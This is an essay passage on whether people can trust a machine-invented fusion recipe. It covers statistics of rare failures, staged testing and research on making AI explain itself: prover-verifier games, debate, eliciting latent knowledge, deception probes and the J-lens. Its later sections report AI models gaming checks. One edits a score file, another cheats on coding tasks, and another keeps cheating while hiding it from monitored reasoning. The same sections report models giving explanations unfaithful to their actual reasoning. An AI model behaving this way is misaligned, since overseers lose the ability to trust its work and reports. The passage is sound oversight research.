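Doctors face the same problem. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who reported no deaths in a series of operations that a complication absent from the series could still happen. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends calculating an upper bound on the rate of such events in small early trials, and choosing the confidence level to suit the decision. If testers wanted 99% confidence instead of 95%, ten successful runs of the fusion device would still leave failure rates of up to 37% possible.

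The bound assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that when a study finds no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. A laboratory that checked its fusion device only for heat and neutrons would have learned nothing about toxic dust, even after 300 runs.

Noticing a harm doesn't show what caused it if the harm also has other causes. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the risk below 2.4 in 1,000. But the researchers expected a few cases even without the drug, so they included similar patients who hadn't received it. Some people living near fusion devices will also get cancer for other reasons, and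 only a comparison group could show whether the devices caused any of the cases.

A record of safe runs is also useful only if future runs resemble past ones. Workers at a German chemical works in Oppau had used small explosive charges to loosen hardened fertiliser about 20,000 times without an accident. In 1921 the fertiliser itself exploded and killed more than 500 people. The factory had recently changed how it dried the fertiliser, which may have made the product more dangerous. Even without that change, 20,000 safe results would have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 6,700, and a rate just below that would still be far too high for an accident of that size.

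The opposite mistake is to treat the upper bound as the best estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators recommend the rule of three for classifying how common some side effects are if they are found only after a drug goes on sale. This can make a side effect seem more common than it is.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should instead combine the clean record with whatever else they know, because a cautious figure can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a town must choose between the fusion device, with 300 good runs, and an old boiler known to fail once in 200 runs. If officials treat the device's 1% bound as its failure rate, they will keep the boiler. But if they start by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, they will estimate from the record that the device has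 about a one in 300 chance of failing on its next run, so it looks like the better choice.

Knowledge from outside the runs matters most when people suspect a particular flaw. Suppose physicists think there is a 50% chance that the recipe contains a flaw that causes one run in 1,000 to fail dangerously. After 300 good runs, they should still put the chance of the flaw at 43%. About 3,000 good runs would bring it down to 5%.

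### Why more testing isn't enough

The same arithmetic applies to flight controls. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. Seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testers can rarely afford more than ten.

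Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement would still take too long, according to Butler and Finelli's calculations using data from an experiment on six programs. In one program, six rounds of fixes had reduced the chance of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

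Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the system follow the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are unrelated, two will almost never fail together. But people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of a program, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

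Testing can't rule out such shared failures either. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could test the system for a century and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would think the system was several hundred times more reliable than it was.

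The same thing could happen with safety switches on the fusion device. If three switches each fail independently once in 1,000 emergencies, all three will fail together once in a billion. But if a tenth of each switch's failures come from a shared cause, such as a thermometer that all three rely on, they will fail together at least once in 10,000 emergencies. Engineers could reduce this risk by giving the switches different physical triggers, such as a neutron counter and a plug that melts and cuts the current.

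Butler and Finelli accept, however, that testers could demonstrate extreme reliability for a system that rarely acts but is quick to test, such as a safety switch that a machine can press a million times in a few weeks. Their figures come from software, which doesn't wear out. The fusion device would contain heated metal, so its failure rate might rise with age, in which case testers would need even more data.

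Later writers on software have mostly agreed. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that engineers can scientifically justify claims of only relatively modest levels of reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that an international safety standard strongly recommends statistical testing for its most critical systems, yet concedes that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

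Engineers build things that fail very rarely by using a theory of how those things fail, rather than by counting successful runs. A bridge engineer measures the strength of the steel, calculates the heaviest likely load and makes the bridge several times stronger than that load requires. Nobody would have such a theory for the fusion device, so people would have to rely on test runs, which are weakest as evidence about rare failures.

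### Yudkowsky and Christiano on checking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the problem is fatal for the most ambitious uses of AI. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) concerns *pivotal acts*, meaning single steps large enough to protect the world from dangerous AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A powerful AI searches through options that people have never considered.
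2. If people can't already carry out a plan themselves, the plan relies on facts about the world that they don't know.
3. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan will do.
4. So no plan is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before using it.

Yudkowsky compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century the complete design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not see why cold air would come out, because they wouldn't know the laws of physics it relies on.

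Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the claim was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also argued that AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as safety research and convincing demonstrations of risk, rather than one enormous act. People can presumably check a small contribution more easily than a plan to save the world.

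Christiano is right that people can check some things they could never have found. Physicists failed for decades to find Landreman's magnetic field, but a reader can confirm in four steps that it satisfies the equations. So step 3 of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't always follow from step 2. People who lack a fact when they receive a plan may learn it from the plan or from an experiment.

Yudkowsky's claim is about everything a plan does, while most checks cover only what the plan is supposed to do. One good run is enough to show that an air conditioner can cool a room, but to show that it does no harm, people would have to consider every place its effects might reach.

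In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley demonstrated a new refrigerant by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. It was neither poisonous nor flammable, the two dangers people knew to look for. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that compounds of this kind would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica. Molina and Rowland could warn of the damage about a decade earlier because they understood the chemistry, but people using a device that no one can explain might have to wait for the damage to learn of it.

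Whether Christiano's confidence or Yudkowsky's pessimism fits better depends on the procedure. Checking is easiest for results such as proofs and computer chips, where people can state what they want and soon see whether they have it. A faulty chip might ruin a calculation, but its owner can unplug it. A recipe for stronger concrete is harder to check because a weakness may take 20 years to appear, though builders can limit the damage by using the concrete in garden walls first.

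Yudkowsky's worry applies best when an effect spreads, lasts, or begins everywhere at once. Examples include a microbe that multiplies outdoors, a chemical that stays in the air, and a plan to reorganise a whole economy. A small test may be impossible, or may leave out what makes them dangerous. The problem would be worse if the machine's training had rewarded designs for passing people's checks.

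The fusion recipe falls between the computer chip and the microbe. A single device in a shielded room is closer to the chip, but a million devices in homes, built from plans that anyone can change, are closer to the microbe.

### Using the recipe in stages

Testers can leave the actions nobody can undo until last. They would start with a very small device, move on to larger ones in isolation, watch for slow damage, and then let a few outsiders use the device. They would publish the 400 steps only at the end, if at all.

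The first device should contain very little fuel, because conservation of energy then limits how much harm it could do. Converting a whole microgram of deuterium into helium-4 would release about 570 kilojoules, enough to bring 1.7 litres of water to the boil. The limit doesn't depend on the machine's theory of how the nuclei fuse. It would fail only if something else in the device, such as the palladium, also released nuclear energy. Radiation would still be a danger, so the shield has to be in place from the start.

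Testing a device this small might reveal overheating, poisonous fumes or unexpected kinds of radiation. It wouldn't reveal dangers that appear only in a larger piece of metal, and the device might not work at all. Even ten successful runs would reveal little about rare failures.

Technicians should test larger devices in a sealed room that they can control from a distance. Deliberately causing faults there, for example by stopping the cooling water, cracking the foil or leaving out a step, would teach them more about how the device fails than hundreds of ordinary runs. They should also give the device to people whose job is to find dangerous ways to use it, since the builders may be too pleased with it to look hard for them. But these tests can only reveal faults that somebody triggers, accidentally or deliberately, and a skilled team in a laboratory can't show what careless owners will do.

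Biologists have worked this way before. In 1974 leading researchers called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different species. The following year, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed to match the strictness of containment to the estimated risk. For some experiments, they recommended weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. American authorities issued rules on this basis in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. The biologists could often estimate the risk from what they knew about the organisms. Testers of the fusion device would have less knowledge from which to estimate the risk, so they would have to start with stricter containment.

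Some damage takes longer to find because it builds up slowly. For example, accepted physics already predicts that neutrons will gradually make steel brittle. American rules require monitoring of a nuclear reactor's vessel if it will receive more than 10¹⁷ fast neutrons per square centimetre over its life. At 100 watts of ordinary deuterium fusion, steel ten centimetres from the foil would reach that threshold in about 17 days. Testers could keep steel samples near the device and break one every month to see how the metal had changed.

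The testers would have more trouble with slow effects that nobody can predict. Engineers often speed up ageing by running a product hot, but they need a theory to convert a month at high temperature into years of normal use. Without one, the testers would have to leave some devices running and wait. Cancers can appear decades after exposure to radiation, so even a five-year trial would miss most of them.

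Wentworth uses leaded petrol as an example of a harm that ordinary testing could hardly have found. Engines ran more smoothly with lead, and the damage to people's health became clear only after decades of use on a huge scale. But some people had recognised the danger in time. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and some scientists warned the next year that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A government committee examined garage workers and drivers over a few months and found no good reason for a ban. The study was too short to settle the question, but people accepted its answer. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

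After the long tests, a company might lend sealed devices to a few thousand users and keep a record of each, so that it could recall them all if something went wrong. This would show how people misuse the device and how dust, children and power cuts affect it. But even if 10,000 devices ran for a year without an accident, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as three accidents per 10,000 devices a year. At that rate, a million devices would cause 300 accidents a year.

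Other laboratories can't independently replicate the result if the recipe is kept secret during these stages. The builders could share the steps with a few laboratories that agree not to pass them on. Those laboratories should include specialists in other fields, who may notice dangers that fusion physicists miss. Secrecy also won't last forever, because people can take a device apart or, once they know it is possible, ask another machine for a similar recipe.

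The risk of early publication grows with the number of groups that have the recipe. If 20 laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe, the chance that at least one will publish is 64%. Donald Hobson, another commenter on Wentworth's scenario, similarly observed that if 99 out of 100 inventors recognise a danger and keep quiet, the public will hear only from the one who missed it. Laboratories can reduce this risk by agreeing not to publish until nearly all of them consent.

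Testers should decide in advance which results would make them stop. These might include radiation that the machine's output didn't predict, heat above 110 watts, or one device that behaves differently from the others. Otherwise, they may be tempted to treat each surprise that hurts nobody as proof that such surprises are harmless. Engineers found damaged rubber seals after several early space shuttle flights, but NASA kept flying. In 1986 a seal failed on *Challenger* and seven people died. NASA managers had put the risk of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, but the 24 earlier successes could rule out only failure rates above 12%.

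Deciding to stop also doesn't help if the device keeps going. Before building a larger device, technicians should cut the current on the smallest one, check that the heat and neutrons stop, and measure how long this takes, since the foil might stay active for another hour.

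## Can the machine be made to explain itself?

Testers of the fusion device would have to move slowly because nobody could tell them how it might fail. An explanation they could follow would remove much of that difficulty. But there may be no explanation people can understand, and even if the machine produces one that sounds right, they would still need a way to tell whether it is true.

### Are some theories closed to human minds?

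In *The beginning of infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch (2011) argues that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that any mind can explain. Part of his argument is that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. If the brain is such a computer, a cleverer machine can differ from people only in speed and memory, and people can make up for both with notes and computers.

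Deutsch also argues that there can't be a boundary beyond which explanation fails. Whatever lay outside it could affect what lay inside, so people couldn't really explain the inside either.

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the opposite conclusion in 1975, separating *problems*, which people can hope to solve, from *mysteries*, which they cannot. Children learn a language from little evidence because their minds are built to learn languages of a certain kind. Chomsky argued that a structure that makes some things easy to learn must make others impossible to learn. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction. Human minds are also products of biology, so he expected them to have limits too.

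In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn defined this idea. He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. His main example was how the brain produces consciousness. People observe consciousness by introspection and the brain through their senses, and McGinn thought neither could give them a concept that connects the two.

Chomsky and McGinn make it plausible that human minds have limits, but they don't show that a theory of hot metal and deuterium lies beyond those limits. Deutsch's argument is weakest in its step from computing to understanding. Beisbart's super-scientist Susan could check every computation and still not understand the result. Fourmilab's sympathetic review of Deutsch's book lists things that might help, including instruments, computers and perhaps our own "intellectually transcendent" descendants.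 But the people standing next to the device still wouldn't understand the theory if their descendants were the only ones who did.

Suppose the only obstacle to understanding the theory behind the fusion recipe is its length. It runs to ten million lines, and a student could follow each one. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, reading it would take nine and a half years. The theory isn't closed by McGinn's definition, because the student can grasp every concept in it, and Deutsch would also count it as understandable. Yet a reader who reached the end would have forgotten most of the beginning and probably couldn't predict what a thicker foil would do. It matters more to the technicians whether somebody can find a shorter version that is accurate enough for their purpose.

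In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) raise the less hopeful possibility that some discoveries may rest on new kinds of mathematics that AI systems can pass to each other but can't explain to people. Trying to understand those discoveries might then only slow progress. They offer this as a provocation, and still hold that physics needs explicit theories that experiments can refute. Nobody can tell in advance whether a particular theory can be taught to people, but researchers have tried to teach people some of what a machine has learned.

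### Teaching grandmasters what a machine had learned

Chess is a convenient place to try, because programs have long been stronger than any human and it is easy to test whether a player has learned something. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lacked:

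1. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers recorded the network's internal numbers along the chosen continuation and along worse ones.
2. They searched for a pattern in these numbers that was stronger at each step of the chosen continuation. Each such pattern was a candidate concept.
3. They collected positions that fitted the pattern and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which had rarely chosen the right move in such positions. They kept the concept if this version then did better on the other positions.
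4. They discarded a concept unless patterns from AlphaZero's games described it consistently better than patterns from human games.

The third step removed most candidates. For 97.6% of them, the researchers couldn't find a suitable earlier version to teach.

They then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and then tried new ones. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles came before the study step and which came after. They never named or described the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

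| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempts the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance slightly weakens the opponent's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and gain an advantage. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster missed this idea but called it "clever" after seeing it.

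The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. This looks too small, because eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement probably isn't just luck, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

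The study also had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. When the researchers taught the earlier versions of AlphaZero, they compared the results with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A second group of grandmasters could have studied such positions too, though few players of that strength are available to recruit.

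Old habits may also have interfered. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, preprint) reports that grandmasters in the final round often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

In this study, the researchers extracted the concepts from AlphaZero, and the grandmasters had to infer them from examples, with no explanation from the machine. Physicists might learn part of the machine's theory in a similar way, by predicting how hundreds of small metal samples will behave and then comparing their answers with the machine's. In chess, though, everyone already had good reason to trust AlphaZero's answers. The physicists would have to measure many of the samples themselves, because otherwise they might learn to reproduce the machine's mistakes.

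### Training a machine to write checkable explanations

A developer can also reward a machine for explanations that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. First they rewarded a language model only for correct final answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

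The researchers then trained two models against each other. A small model, the *verifier*, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the *prover*, earned a reward for solutions that the verifier rated highly. These had to be correct when the prover played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions of both kinds, then trained the prover against that verifier.

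The ideal outcome, which real models can only approach, has two properties. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. *Soundness* means that no prover of the same kind can make the verifier accept a wrong solution.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. The contractors also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although they had taken no part in the training. But the helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. For the fusion recipe, it might mean accepting 60 watts from a device with a checkable explanation instead of 100 watts from one without, which seems worthwhile.

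The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust. The researchers couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems, but a checker may be too weak to follow what it is checking. Nobody knows how far physicists can be behind the fusion machine before they can't follow what they are checking.

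The method also needs problems with known answers, because the rewards depend on which solutions are correct. Physicists could supply many such problems about ordinary devices and hope that the machine still explains itself clearly when it moves on to fusion. Training a sneaky prover also has a drawback. In a pilot study whose design the researchers consider flawed, its mistakes became harder for the contractors to spot from round to round.

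### Letting two machines argue

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so that the judge could reach the truth about questions too hard for a person to answer alone.

In early tests, the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see, and they supported their answers with quotations. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be lying. But Kirchner and colleagues point out that the debaters in such tests have more information than the judge, not more ability. A judge who sees a verified quotation can understand it immediately, whereas a physicist might not understand either side's argument about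 the foil.

Later work has moved closer to that situation. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people, including some sceptics of mainstream medicine, to judge disputed claims about Covid-19. The judges were about 10% more accurate after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one. In the same year, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested overseers that were much weaker than the models they oversaw. The gap in ratings was equivalent to one at which a chess player would score about ten points out of eleven against a weaker opponent. The honest side won about 52% of the debates, and in three other oversight games the overseer succeeded less than 14% of the time.

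A dishonest debater can also hide one false step among a thousand plausible ones, and the honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find that step. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a debate in which one side has to state the probability that each of the other side's claims is true. They proved that an honest debater could win with little more computing power than its opponent. Their proof assumes that tiny changes in those probabilities don't affect the conclusion, an assumption that may not hold for an argument of ten million lines.

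For the fusion recipe, debate would be most useful if it led to a disagreement that physicists could settle in the laboratory. For example, if one machine's argument implied that the foil's resistance falls in the first hour and the other's implied that it rises, the physicists could measure the resistance without understanding either argument.

### A convincing explanation may not be the real reason

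If a student guesses an answer and then finds a sound proof of it, the proof is good evidence for the answer even though it played no part in the guess. Kirchner and colleagues likewise separate a legible solution, which people can check, from an account of how the model reached it. The distinction matters little when people can check every step, but it matters more for the fusion machine. If the machine's explanation isn't what led it to the recipe, the recipe's success is much weaker evidence for the explanation.

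In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model instead described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues compare this with the way people make up reasons for their own behaviour (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). In one experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph, and many people explained why they had chosen that face.

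Many language models now write out their reasoning before answering, but this text can also omit things that influenced the answer. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in California, described a harder version of the problem in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In it, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined a machine that guards a diamond. The machine can predict that a thief will take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, but its owners see only the camera's image. *Latent knowledge* is information like this, which a model uses in its predictions but doesn't include in its answers.

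Suppose the fusion machine's internal calculations predict that the device will get hot without any fusion, and that the heat will trigger a faulty neutron detector. Physicists want the machine to report this. They train it by asking "Does fusion occur?" about many simple devices and rewarding answers that match their own conclusions. It could learn to answer in either of two ways:

- *Direct translation:* it reports what its calculations predict about the device.
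- *Human simulation:* it predicts what the physicists will conclude from the evidence they see, and reports that.

| What happens in the device | What the physicists see | Answer by direct translation | Answer by human simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays cold | No heat or neutrons | No | No |
| Deuterium fuses | Heat and neutrons | Yes | Yes |
| It gets hot without fusion | Heat and false neutron counts | No | Yes |

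Both ways of answering get full reward as long as the physicists are right. They give different answers only when the evidence is misleading, which is when the physicists need help. More training of the same kind could make things worse, because if a misleading case gets into the training examples, the physicists will reward the answer "yes" and push the machine towards human simulation.

One proposed remedy is to favour whichever way of answering needs less computation, because predicting what a physicist will believe seems to need a lot. But translating the machine's concepts into human ones could need even more. ARC asked the public for ideas and awarded $274,000 in prizes in 2022, but none of the proposals was a complete solution.

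ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case its researchers could imagine, but a method that usually worked would still be useful. Physicists could test such a method by building devices that deceive most observers and seeing whether the machine's answers expose the trick. A method that passed could still fail on a trick that nobody had thought to include.

### Reading the machine's internals

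Researchers can look for information inside the machine instead of asking it. A *probe* is a simple formula that takes some of a network's internal numbers and estimates, for example, whether an answer is deceptive. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built probes that caught at least 95% of a model's deceptive answers in their tests while flagging 1% of ordinary chat. They still considered the probes too unreliable to be a main defence. Probes also have ARC's problem, because people have to label the training examples. A probe for "true" and a probe for "what people believe" would give the same answers wherever people are right.

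Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method that doesn't need such labels. Their *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, shows which words a model's current internal activity makes it more likely to produce, now or later. A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each layer, the researchers calculated

J = average of ∂(activity in the last layer) / ∂(activity in this layer)

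The fraction measures how much a small change in this layer alters the last one, at the same point in the text or later. The average is taken over a thousand pieces of text to capture the activity's general effect rather than its effect in one sentence. To read a layer, the researchers multiply its activity by J and convert the result into a list of words, as the model does with its last layer when it produces the next word.

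The words can show steps that the model never writes down. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared on the list before the model answered 8. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6, so the pattern helped produce the answer.

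Gurnee and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One model cheated on programming tasks. When it began to answer ordinary programming requests, its lists included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while an unmodified model's lists contained almost no such words. A more practical example comes from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The auditors asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. As it wrote the false values, "manipulation" appeared on the list.

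In another experiment, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer so that it chose an option the model had previously rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lists, yet the model still argued for the option in 88% of cases. Someone reading only the text would have seen no sign of conflict.

These results come mostly from Anthropic's study of its own models. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated some of them on a publicly available model. In the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda expects the method to miss important things and to raise many false alarms. He thinks it is more useful for suggesting what might be going on than for confirming it.

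A list of words also would not come close to answering the physicists' question. If "fake" appeared while the machine wrote step 317, it might refer to the heat, the neutron counts or the possibility that the whole request was a test. The J-lens finds only concepts that correspond to single *tokens*, the words and word fragments in a model's vocabulary. If the theory relied on a concept that people lack, there would be no word for the J-lens to find. The method used on AlphaZero can find concepts without names, but it depends on comparing good and bad continuations, so physicists would have to know which of the machine's predictions were good.

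The reasoning that models write out is still the easiest thing to read, but it may become less useful. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating. The mentions became rarer, but much of the cheating continued. In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. Shalyt and colleagues note that some language models have begun to reason in internal numbers instead of words, which would leave even less to read.

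### What understanding adds to trust

Physicists with enough evidence that the recipe worked might wonder why they should still want an explanation. In 2022 Krenn, whose program had designed puzzling quantum experiments, and another group of colleagues considered what it would mean for AI to contribute to scientific understanding. They drew on the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a theory if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculations. For example, a physicist who understands gases can tell that a sealed tin will burst in a fire before working out the pressure.

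Krenn's group described three ways AI could help. It can reveal details that people can't otherwise observe, as a microscope does, or suggest surprising ideas that people then explain. In the most ambitious case, the machine understands something itself and can teach it to a human expert. The group proposed a test in which a referee questions a student and tries to tell whether the student's teacher was a human or a machine. The fusion machine has produced only a recipe, so it hasn't yet come close to passing.

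Such a test has to examine what the student can do, because people are poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. In 2024 Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, warned that AI could produce similar illusions in science. Researchers may think they understand something because a tool predicts it well. They may also think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tool. Messeri and Crockett relied mainly on studies of how people think and depend on each other's knowledge, so they showed that the danger is plausible but not how common it is.

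Physicists could test for such an illusion by giving the machine's explanation to one group and an equally fluent but false one to another, then asking both to predict the results of new experiments without the machine's help. If the groups did equally well, the machine's explanation would have taught the first group nothing useful.

A physicist who passed this test could solve some problems without the machine's help. If the device stayed cold, the physicist might recognise from the foil's colour that too little deuterium had entered the foil, instead of considering hundreds of possible changes. If the palladium ran out, they might know which of its properties mattered and look for a cheaper metal with the same property. A technician who simply trusted the instructions would have to ask the machine about both problems, which would work only while the machine was available and its answers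 could be trusted.

The physicist could also notice dangers that nobody had thought to ask about, without needing the whole theory. If they had learned only that fusion speeds up as the deuterium atoms are squeezed closer together, they would soon ask what happens when a device is crushed in a car accident, even if none of the 400 steps mentioned pressure and every run so far had gone well.
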